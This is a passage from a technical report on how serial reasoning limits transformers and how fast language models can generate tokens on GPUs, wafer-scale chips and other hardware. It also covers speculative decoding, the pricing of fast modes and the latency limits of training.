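The last row, from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, means that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought is universal. But a real model has to stop when its text fills its context window, the longest text it can handle.

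These results are partly idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal assume, for instance, that attention spreads its weight exactly evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores all others. They also prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

A chain of only log n tokens adds little because a parallel machine can try every possible chain at once. Twenty yes-or-no tokens have about a million possible sequences, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. A thousand tokens have far too many possible sequences to check this way.

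The tokens also have to carry results forward. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each token it would have needed to solve the problem. It did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it more passes but contained no results for the next pass to build on.

### Feeding back numbers instead of words

A network can also send its internal lists of numbers through the same layers again without turning them into tokens. Researchers call this latent thought, and a transformer that reuses its layers this way is called a looped transformer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes earlier proofs that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. When the number of iterations grows only as log n,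 looped transformers can do strictly more than chain of thought.

The difference arises because each loop updates every position in the text, while each pass of chain of thought adds one token. To trace a million swaps of the cups, a looped transformer could merge neighbouring swaps in about 20 loops, while a model that writes down the cups' order after each swap needs a million passes. The looped transformer does about ten times as much work, making about 20 million updates against about two million for reading the swaps and writing the orders, but it takes 50,000 times fewer sequential steps. Looping has no comparable advantage on problems whose steps can't be merged this way.

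### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalize these results into the serial scaling hypothesis. They argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more sequential steps, and that more parallel computation is not enough. The argument assumes that NC is smaller than P, so that inherently serial problems exist. They classify common methods as follows, where "yes" means that a method can solve such problems in general if its chain of steps grows with the input.

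| Method | Parallel? | Solves inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network, one pass | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC0 network | No | No |

They prove a new theorem about decision-making, using a game. The player sees a circuit and a plain chain of k gates, keeps one of them, and then picks gates from it. If every gate it picks outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked. A nearly optimal player keeps the circuit when the deepest 1 in it lies well beyond depth k, and keeps the chain when k is much larger than that depth. Its choices across chains of every length therefore give an estimate of how deep the 1s in the circuit go. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis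 proved in 1988 that even roughly estimating this depth is P-complete, so no fast parallel method can play the game nearly optimally unless NC equals P. The game is artificial, and it is unknown how often real decisions have this structure.

Their case that mathematical questions are inherently serial is weaker. In a school word problem, some quantities depend on others, so the solution looks like a circuit of arithmetic operations, and evaluating such circuits is P-complete in general. But a school problem has only a handful of steps, so the general result doesn't show that it is one of the hard cases.

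The last row of the table, on diffusion models, is the most surprising. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image, a video or a piece of text remains. Liu and colleagues prove that this process adds only a constant amount of depth, even though each step works on the result of the one before. If the network that removes the noise is in TC0, and the model would solve a problem with high probability after infinitely many steps, then the problem is in TC0.

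The proof uses an earlier result on how fast diffusion converges. The error from stopping after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in the set of correct outputs. If d stays constant, some fixed number of steps brings the error below one half for inputs of any length. Each step is a pass through a constant-depth network, so the whole computation also has constant depth. Taking a majority vote over many parallel runs then makes the answer reliable.

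The theorem has conditions that matter in practice. The network must have learned to estimate well how to remove noise, because a network trained for another purpose could use the steps as a genuine serial chain. The dimension d must also stay small as problems get larger. A diffusion model that writes out longer reasoning for harder problems may break this condition, so the theorem does not rule out serial reasoning by diffusion. The proof shows that suitable random numbers exist for the runs in the vote, but finding them could take exponential time.

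Liu and colleagues also point out that diffusion models gain little from extra steps. Image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and diffusion language models do about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. This fits the theorem, but it would also happen if the tests didn't need much depth.

### One long answer or many short ones

Generating ten answers of 2,000 tokens takes about as much computation as generating one answer of 20,000 tokens, apart from the extra attention computation that a longer text needs. The longest chain of sequential steps is ten times as long in the single answer, so comparing the two at an equal token budget tests whether depth helps. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is the usual way to combine many short answers.

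In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to reason for as long as the user asks. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each maths problem and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A correct answer added 1 point to the reward, and each token above or below the requested length subtracted 0.0003. On maths problems, the trained model missed the requested length by about 3 per cent on average.

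They tested it at four lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the last. Words associated with checking and correcting earlier steps were about twice as common in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512, which suggests the model used some of the extra length to work on its own results. Longer reasoning helped less on a test of general knowledge.

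Liu and colleagues plot data from this experiment for four mathematics tests. Longer chains consistently scored higher than majority voting among shorter ones at the same token budget. This is the best evidence here for the value of depth, although it comes from one small model and chains of a few thousand tokens.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used a simpler method to make a model reason for longer. They trained a model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. Whenever it was about to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, they blocked the marker and added the word "Wait". On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised its score from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two questions. The gains levelled off after six interventions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

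They also report that majority voting over up to 64 answers did not match longer reasoning, and Liu and colleagues cite this as support for their hypothesis. But the comparison mixes the effect of depth with the effect of training, because the votes came from the original model and the long reasoning came from the model with the extra training. Even without "Wait", the retrained model scored 50 per cent on the competition, compared with 27 per cent for the original.

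When Muennighoff and colleagues compared methods on the retrained model, a parallel search did better than a single long chain of reasoning, and its score rose faster with more tokens. The search ran 16 lines of reasoning at once, while a separate model scored the steps to decide which lines to continue. At the largest setting, the single chain overflowed the context window on 12 of the 30 questions and its score dropped sharply. The token count excludes the scoring model's work, which somewhat favours the search. The search is also only partly parallel, since each line still builds on its own earlier steps.

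Longer answers can also be less accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues had their model answer repeatedly until a response was shorter than a set limit, and stricter limits gave better scores. They suspect that short answers tend to come from attempts that started well, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) applies this idea in a voting rule that divides the number of votes for an answer by the logarithm of the length of the solutions that reached it. With 16 solutions from each of three reasoning models, the rule clearly beat ordinary voting on competition mathematics.

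*S* (2025) combines the two approaches to write programs, producing several in parallel and improving each one in turn. On its best model, the combination beat voting among 16 programs by 9.9 per cent and beat two rounds of debugging a single program by 15.6 per cent. Voting therefore did better than debugging, but producing 16 programs and repairing one program twice do not take equal amounts of computation.

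Voting can fail for reasons unrelated to depth. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks on websites and vote on each action before taking it. On one set of tasks, ten candidate actions raised the success rate from 38.8 to 43.2 per cent, and twenty raised it no further. On another, twenty candidates lowered it from 22.6 to 15.1 per cent, probably because candidates with the same meaning but different wording split the vote. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model to group equivalent answers before the votes are counted.

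Overall, these experiments suggest that depth works better than plain voting on mathematics, but they don't show that a single long chain works better than every parallel method. A search that can identify good partial results gains more from parallel work than a vote that only counts final answers.

### Deeper networks against wider ones

A designer can also add layers to the network itself. Liu and colleagues present results from a 2025 experiment in which Kevin Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks to control simulated bodies. On a task with a humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units.

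The number of connections between two layers grows with the square of their width, so the wider network had roughly 128 times as many. Doubling the depth helped more than greatly increasing the work per step. But of the three tasks compared, this one had the most complex body and movements, and both networks have a small, fixed depth. The result shows that a few extra layers can make a network much better at learning a skill, but not that controlling a body is inherently serial.

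### Do the theorems matter at practical sizes?

TC0 is defined by what happens as inputs grow without limit, but every real model has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results allow for transformers solving hard problems when the input is short. In principle, a large enough table could hold the answer to every input that fits in a context window, so no theorem of this kind rules out anything for a particular model.

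Their proof also uses circuits too large to build. If a model holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits at each position, a lookup table for one position needs 2^65,536 rows. Real transformers get the same results by ordinary arithmetic, with far fewer operations. The useful part of the proof is its observation that circuit depth depends on the number of layers rather than the length of the text.

How much this theoretical limit matters depends on the problem. If each layer could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, 20 layers would be enough to trace a million swaps of the cups. Large models have more layers than that, so the limit would rarely affect them. When they fail at such tasks without writing out intermediate steps, the more likely reason is that they didn't learn the shortcut in training.

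Some problems, such as predicting Rule 110, have no known shortcut. A network that advances the pattern by one row per layer would reach row 96 in 96 layers. Jumping ten rows per layer would take it to row 960, but each cell depends on 21 cells ten rows earlier, so each layer would need the equivalent of a table with about two million entries. Reaching row 10,000 would take jumps of more than 100 rows, and a table with more than 2^200 entries. No known method of reasonable size can predict that row exactly in a single pass, even though the starting row could easily fit into the context window.

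Asymptotic theory can also make a machine look less serial than it is. A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits of memory has a finite number of states, so in theory a machine could merge its updates in pairs, just as with the cups. Liu and colleagues' "yes" for recurrent networks therefore holds only if the memory grows with the input. But even a thousand bits of memory allow 2^1,000 states, and no machine could store a table of what an update does to each one, so in practice the network has to take its steps in order.

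Kolaitis and Sengupta see relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. In the meantime, a buyer can count a model's sequential steps. A single pass has as many steps as the model has layers, and each token written adds another pass. A task that needs more steps is still possible for a transformer, but the model has to write more tokens, one after another.

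A model that can run programs can hand some of these chains to an ordinary processor. For Rule 110, it can write a few lines of code and have the processor compute the 10,000 rows, which takes far less time than writing them out as tokens. This works when the model can write down an exact procedure. When it has to choose what to try next at each step, it has to do the steps itself, which takes the number of tokens in the longest line of reasoning multiplied by the time per token.

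## Calculating how fast a model can run on real chips

A language model's *serial speed* is the number of tokens per second it produces in a single answer. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes more than three minutes, regardless of how many other answers the data centre is producing. The time per token depends on how fast the chips can read the model's parameters, do the arithmetic and exchange results.

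### What happens when a model writes a token

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many thousands of calculations at once. The processing circuits of one such chip, the H100, can hold only a little data at a time, so the model's parameters, also called weights, sit in 80 gigabytes of separate memory next to the circuits. The H100 can read data from this memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, a rate called its memory bandwidth.

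To write one token, the hardware goes through these steps:

1. It reads the first layer's weights from memory.
2. It multiplies them by the list of numbers that represents the latest token. For the attention step, it also reads the results it stored for earlier tokens.
3. If several chips share the layer, they exchange their partial results.
4. It repeats all this for every other layer, and the last layer's output determines the new token.

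Each token needs the same weights, so the chips read the whole model from memory once per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) turns these steps into a formula for the time per token. The simplest version leaves out the attention step, which takes little time when the text is short.

### One chip serving many users

This calculation assumes a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the size of Llama 3 70B, Meta's 2024 model. It is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. A real H100 can't hold that much, so the calculation also assumes one with extra memory.

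Reading 140 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second takes 41.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic is 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, which takes only 0.14 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip can multiply some weights while it reads others, so the longer of the two times decides:

time per token = the larger of (weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ FLOP/s).

A single user gets 24 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Providers avoid this waste by batching, or processing the next token for many users each time the chip reads the weights.

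| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 42 ms | 24 | 2,400 |
| 300 | 42 ms | 24 | 7,100 |
| 600 | 84 ms | 12 | 7,100 |

A chip can serve up to about 300 users at once with almost no loss of speed. The rent stays the same, so the cost per token at 300 users is about 300 times lower than for one user. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so a larger batch slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token. Batching can't make anyone's answer faster, and someone who rented the whole chip would still get 24 tokens a second.

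Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, a single user's pass reads about 3 per cent of the expert weights. Larger batches read more because different users' tokens can need different experts. If the choices are independent, a batch of 32 users reads about 64 per cent of the expert weights, and a batch of 128 reads 98 per cent. Smaller batches can therefore make such a model faster, but they raise the cost per token.

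### Splitting the model across chips

A provider can run a model faster than one chip could read its weights by splitting every layer across several chips. Ten chips can read the weights in a tenth of the time, but each computes only part of every sum, so they have to combine their results before continuing.

A standard transformer layer contains four multiplications that must run one after another. One prepares the attention step, one processes its result, and two make up the small network that follows. Each ends in an exchange between chips, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token.

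An exchange takes time even when there is little to send. Erdil assumes 1 microsecond for each hop from one chip to the next. The best way to slice large tables of weights is along both their rows and their columns, so with N chips each exchange involves a group of about √N. If the group passes its results round a ring, adding them up takes √N − 1 hops, and handing out the total takes as many again. The full formula is then

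time per token = 2a(√N − 1) + R/N.

Here R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, 41.8 milliseconds. The other constant, a, is layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop, or 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond = 0.32 milliseconds. The formula assumes that the batch is small enough for reading the weights to take longer than the arithmetic, and that the connections between chips can carry any amount of data.

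| H100 chips | Reading | Communication | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| 16 | 2.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 221 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 ms | 19.8 ms | 19.9 ms | 50 |

The fastest arrangement is where one more chip would add as much communication time as it saves in reading time. The extra chip saves about R/N² and adds about a/√N. Setting these equal gives

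N = (R/a)^(2/3),

which is 131^(2/3), or about 26 chips. Erdil's own figure is 234 tokens a second rather than 236, because he rounds the bandwidth down to 3.3 terabytes a second. Cost plays no part in this limit. Even if chips were free, a provider who wanted the fastest possible answer would stop at 26.

For very large groups, engineers would replace the ring with a branching tree, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the group's size. The last rows of the table therefore overstate the delay. But enlarging the group still increases the delay, and the reading time is already so short that it can barely fall further.

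According to Erdil, communication delay also explains why adding chips can't keep speeding up a model at the rate the researcher Jacob Steinhardt described in 2022. Steinhardt pointed out that, going by bandwidth and arithmetic alone, eight times as many chips should run a model four times as fast at only twice the cost per token, and that this should work repeatedly.

At 236 tokens a second, the model runs about 19,000 layers a second, or one every 53 microseconds. If each layer counts as one neural step, the model would take 38 seconds to run the 720,000 steps in an hour of human thought.

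### Why faster memory helps so little

At the best number of chips, a√N equals R/N, so communication takes twice as long as reading, apart from a small constant. In the example, reading takes 1.6 of the 4.2 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth halves only the reading time, which saves 0.8 milliseconds, or 19 per cent.

The provider can do slightly better by using fewer chips. With memory twice as fast, the best number drops from 26 to 16, which also shortens communication time. The total becomes 3.2 milliseconds, 24 per cent less than before.

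The general rule comes from putting the best N back into the formula:

shortest time per token = 3 × a^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2a.

For large models the last term hardly matters, so the time is roughly proportional to the cube root of R, and halving R cuts it by about 21 per cent. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 has the same effect on R as doubling the bandwidth, and also makes the model only modestly faster.

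Cutting communication helps more, because the time depends on a to the power of two-thirds. Halving either the delay per hop or the number of exchanges would cut the time in the example to 2.7 milliseconds, or 364 tokens a second. Google's PaLM models came close to halving the exchanges by running the attention step and the small network in parallel, which can reduce four exchanges per layer to two.

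The formula also shows how a model's design affects its speed. Doubling the number of layers doubles both R and a, so each token takes twice as long. The deeper network does more sequential steps per token, but no more per second. Doubling the width of the layers gives the model four times as many weights but adds no exchanges, so the time per token rises by only 60 to 70 per cent.

### How the formula compares with real services

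Erdil compared his predictions with speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured in 2024. The table leaves out services on specialised chips.

| Model | Best number of H100s | Predicted maximum | Fastest service measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 tokens/s | about 400 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 tokens/s | about 150 |

The real services reached 41 and 64 per cent of the maximum. Some shortfall is expected because a provider wants profit rather than the highest possible speed. The simple formula also leaves out fixed delays. With Nvidia's standard software, starting an exchange takes about 7 microseconds, and starting each multiplication takes about 4. With 320 of each, these delays add about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which nearly doubles the time in the example.

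Erdil's fuller model includes these delays and the limits on how much data the connections can carry. Erdil also assumes that chips sustain only 75 per cent of their advertised memory bandwidth and 70 per cent of their advertised FLOP/s. On these assumptions, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s, even with its weights stored in 8 bits.

Two other comparisons support the simple version. Designers add layers roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the parameter count, so the time per token should grow roughly as the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

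Chips made by the company Groq can be used to test whether speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. They read memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as fast as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so Groq's service should be about 2.9 times as fast as services on Nvidia chips. It was generally two to three times as fast as the quickest of them. Erdil warns against reading too much into such agreement, since it partly depends on omitted effects cancelling out.

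### Letting a small model guess ahead

Everything so far assumes that the model runs once for every token. Speculative decoding gets round this by having a smaller, faster model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Checking five tokens takes hardly longer than writing one, because the chips read the large model's weights once in either case. The procedure works like this:

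1. The small model drafts, say, five tokens and records the probability q that it gave each of them.
2. The large model calculates, in a single pass, the probability p that it would have given each one.
3. Starting from the left, the program accepts a token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated more likely than the small one did, in proportion to the difference.

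The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the user loses no quality. If each drafted token has the same chance α of being accepted, a round with k drafted tokens produces on average

(1 − α^k) / (1 − α)

tokens. When Erdil tested pairs of Llama models, α was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. With α at 0.8 and five drafted tokens, each round yields 3.4 tokens on average. At the simple formula's best speeds, five drafts from the 8-billion-parameter model take 5.2 milliseconds and the large model's check takes 4.2. That comes to 2.8 milliseconds per token, or about 360 tokens a second instead of 236.

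Drafting more tokens at once soon stops helping, because one wrong guess invalidates every guess after it. The gain also depends on how predictable the text is and how much faster the small model runs. In Erdil's fuller model, drafting raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66 per cent and doubles that of Llama 3.1 405B at a fixed cost per token. He also found that the best combination of price and speed on the market for Llama 3 70B could not be achieved without a method of this kind. Providers were therefore probably already using one, so a buyer who added the gain to a measured speed would probably be counting it twice.

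### Keeping the weights beside the processors

A different kind of chip can avoid much of the reading and communication time. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips, but the American company Cerebras leaves it whole. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer has 900,000 small processors with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second. That is about 6,300 times the H100's bandwidth.

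The 70-billion-parameter model fits on four wafers, each holding about a quarter of the layers. A token passes through them in turn, and only a short list of numbers crosses from one wafer to the next. All the exchanges within a layer stay on one wafer. Reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes under 7 microseconds in total, compared with 41.8 milliseconds on one H100.

If reading the weights were the only thing that took time, the model would produce about 150,000 tokens a second. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, reports that Cerebras hardware ran a Llama model of this size at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and 2,000 in October. At 2,000 tokens a second, each token takes 500 microseconds, about 75 times as long as reading the weights, so faster memory would barely increase the speed.

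Cerebras wafers now also run much more capable models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that a limited group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. According to Cerebras, the model has the same weights at the same precision as in the standard service, so the gain does not come from a smaller or simplified model.

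Whole tasks speed up by less than writing does. Cerebras measured a gain of 5.6 times on a sample of professional work and 6.9 times on difficult exam questions. Amdahl's law explains the difference. If writing became 14 times as fast and a whole task only 5.6 times, then about 12 per cent of the original time was spent on something else, such as running programs or waiting for a web page. These figures come from the seller, though they are less flattering than the headline speed.

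Wafers have serious drawbacks for anyone who wants cheap tokens. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares the 44 gigabytes of memory on a wafer with the 288 on a single recent Nvidia GPU. The wafer's connections to the outside carry only 150 gigabytes a second, so refilling its memory would take about 0.3 seconds. The weights therefore have to stay on the wafer, and a large model needs many wafers. Each crossing between wafers adds a fixed delay. To keep ten wafers busy, a provider also needs at least ten groups of requests in progress, all of which take up scarce memory. Xie and colleagues conclude that wafers are faster but that GPUs produce far more tokens for the same money.

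Conventional GPUs have also become faster at serving individual users. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that this newer and stronger model runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second, and eight times that is about 430. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips, which suggests that fixed software delays like those in Erdil's fuller model were still large enough to be worth reducing.

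Some chips are faster still because they give up flexibility. Willison describes one from the start-up Taalas that is built to run a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reaches 17,000 tokens a second. He also got at least 500 tokens a second from a diffusion language model, DiffusionGemma. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because a diffusion model works on many tokens in the same pass, so the speed at which text appears doesn't show how many steps the model takes one after another.

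### What buyers pay for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists the price as $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25, for about 2.5 times the speed. The price of faster output has fallen a good deal since then.

| Service | Speed against standard | Price against standard | Price per million output tokens |
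|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast, November 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast | 1.8 times (measured) | 2 times | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times | $300 |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Ultrafast on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027, and six times after that.

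Anthropic's multiple fell from six to two within nine months, while the advertised gain in speed stayed the same. The models are different, and the hardware may be too, but the drop suggests that the first price reflected demand more than running costs. Xie and colleagues believed the Opus 4.6 fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product. They spent 80 per cent of their AI budget on it in April 2026, so some buyers thought the speed was worth the price.

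The advertised speed is usually a maximum. When Xie and colleagues checked Opus 4.6's fast mode using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, its speed had dropped from over 100 tokens a second to about 70. Standard mode ran at about 40, so customers were by then paying six times as much for 1.75 times the speed. The "1.8 times" in the table is also a measurement. The software company Vercel records the speeds its customers get. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists 47 tokens a second for the standard service, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that Fast mode for this model has no guaranteed speed.

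GPT-6 Astra's standard service takes about 170 seconds to produce an 8,000-token answer and charges 40 cents for the output. Ultrafast takes 21 seconds if it reaches its full speed, and charges $2.40. The extra $2 saves about two and a half minutes, which is worth it if an engineer would otherwise sit waiting, but not if the job runs overnight.

### Repeating the calculation for another chip or model

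For a model on GPUs, the data sheets supply most of the numbers:

1. Multiply the parameters by the bytes per parameter, and divide by one chip's memory bandwidth. This gives R. For a model with experts that serves one user at a time, count only the active parameters.
2. Multiply the number of layers by the exchanges per layer (usually four) and the delay per hop. This gives a.
3. The best number of chips is (R/a)^(2/3), or one if the result is less than one. If those chips can't hold the whole model and its users' stored attention data, use more.
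4. The time per token is 2a(√N − 1) + R/N.
5. Work out the arithmetic time, 2 × active parameters × users ÷ (N × FLOP/s). If it is longer than R/N, use it in place of R/N.
6. Take about half the resulting speed as a forecast for a real service, in line with the measured results.
7. Divide the number of tokens in the longest line of reasoning by that speed, and add the time for tools and for anything else the model has to wait for.

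Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. With 8-bit weights on H100s, R is 121 milliseconds and a is 0.504 milliseconds. The best number of chips is about 39, which gives 8.4 milliseconds per token, or 119 tokens a second. Half of that speed is about 60 tokens a second, close to the 56 given by Erdil's square-root rule, which he found consistent with the leading services on Nvidia chips. At 56 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer would take nearly three minutes.

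The first two steps change for hardware with a different layout. On wafers, for example, reading takes almost no time, so speed depends mainly on the delays within and between wafers. Makers rarely publish those delays, so a measured speed for a model of similar size is a better starting point than the formula.

### Mistakes that make hardware look faster

Sellers often quote throughput, the total tokens produced per second for all users, which can be high even when each user's answer arrives slowly. In one of Erdil's efficient arrangements for Llama 3 70B, eight H100s serve 127 users at 69 tokens a second each, for a total of almost 8,800 tokens a second. A 10,000-token answer takes two minutes and 25 seconds at the speed each user gets. Mistaking throughput for serial speed would give an estimate of just over a second.

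Long texts slow a model down because the attention step reads stored data about every earlier token. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of this data for each new token. For one user, this adds only 15 per cent to the 244 gigabytes of weights they already read. But each user's text needs its own stored data, while the weights are shared, so for 50 such users the chips must read 1.8 terabytes of stored data per step, over seven times as much as the weights. Batching then no longer lowers the cost per token. At $2 an hour for an H100, Erdil estimates that reading this data alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

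Texts of that length are common in some kinds of work. Xie and colleagues found a median input of about 96,000 tokens in a sample of 432,000 requests from programming tools. Designers can compress the stored data, as in DeepSeek-V3, which needs about 60 kilobytes per token. Faster memory also helps much more with long texts than with short ones. NVIDIA reports that its Groq 3 LPX hardware, which schedules all communication between chips in advance, ran the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. Buyers need a speed measured at the length of text their job requires.

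Peak FLOP/s predicts serial speed poorly, and the advertised peak may include multiplications the chip never performs. Cerebras advertises 125 × 10^15 FLOP/s for its wafer, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because they involve a zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 × 10^15. Even a peak that excludes skipped multiplications can greatly overestimate the speed for one user. The 26 H100s in the worked example have a combined peak of 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and dividing that by the work per token gives 186,000 tokens a second. For a single user they produce 236 tokens a second, which uses about 0.13 per cent of their arithmetic capacity.

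## Judging what more chips and more copies can speed up

A 70-billion-parameter model can produce a single answer faster with up to about 26 H100s, but adding more slows it down. Large AI companies own hundreds of thousands of chips and use most of them to train new models and to run many copies of finished ones, where different limits apply.

### How training is split among chips

Training is a long series of small corrections. The program runs the model on a batch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then begins the next batch.

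Each training update starts from the parameters the last one produced, so updates have to happen in order. But there is plenty of work within each update for chips to share, and *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to share it.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the batch and a copy of the model | Gradients, once per update |
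| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every table of weights | Partial sums, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Each layer group's results |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts, in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to an expert |

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line, in which groups of chips sit idle when no work has reached them. If eight groups each hold an eighth of the layers and the whole batch goes through at once, only one group works at a time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces lets the first group start on the second piece while the second group works on the first piece. With N groups and m pieces, each group is idle for (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m) of the time, which here is 7/39, or 18 per cent. A newer schedule fills this idle time with parts of the gradient calculation that no other group is waiting for.

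Each method of parallelism needs more communication the further engineers push it, so it is best to combine methods. If only network traffic mattered, the best way to use 16 times as many chips for a model without experts would be to double both data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism.

### The critical batch size

A company with spare chips could also enlarge the batch. A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, so a larger sample makes it more accurate and justifies a bigger step. While batches are small, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. The batch size beyond which more text hardly improves the estimate is called the *critical batch size*.

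Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for it in 2018. If c is the critical batch size and b the actual one, an update gives 1/(1 + c/b) of the improvement that an infinitely large batch would. The table shows the effect on a whole run.

| Batch size | Improvement per update | Updates, compared with the fewest possible | Text processed, compared with the least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
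| c/10 | 9% of maximum | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| c | 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10c | 91% | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100c | 99% | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Going from c to 100c takes about 50 times as much computation and only halves the number of updates.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because it takes more text to detect the errors that remain. How fast it rises is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the computation spent on training, and that training uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule known as Chinchilla scaling. A run with 1,000 times as much computation then needs 32 times as much text but allows a batch only 3.2 times as large, so it takes ten times as many updates. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would mean only about three times as many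 updates.

### The latency wall

Training takes at least as long as the number of successive updates multiplied by the shortest possible time for one update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to work out the largest run that could ever finish in three months:

1. Their simplified model has 100 blocks with two multiplications each. An update passes through all of them forwards and then backwards, which makes 400 multiplications in a row.
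2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however small the piece on each chip. About half of that is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on an Nvidia A100, and the rest allows for communication. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months leave time for 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.3 × 10^14 parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

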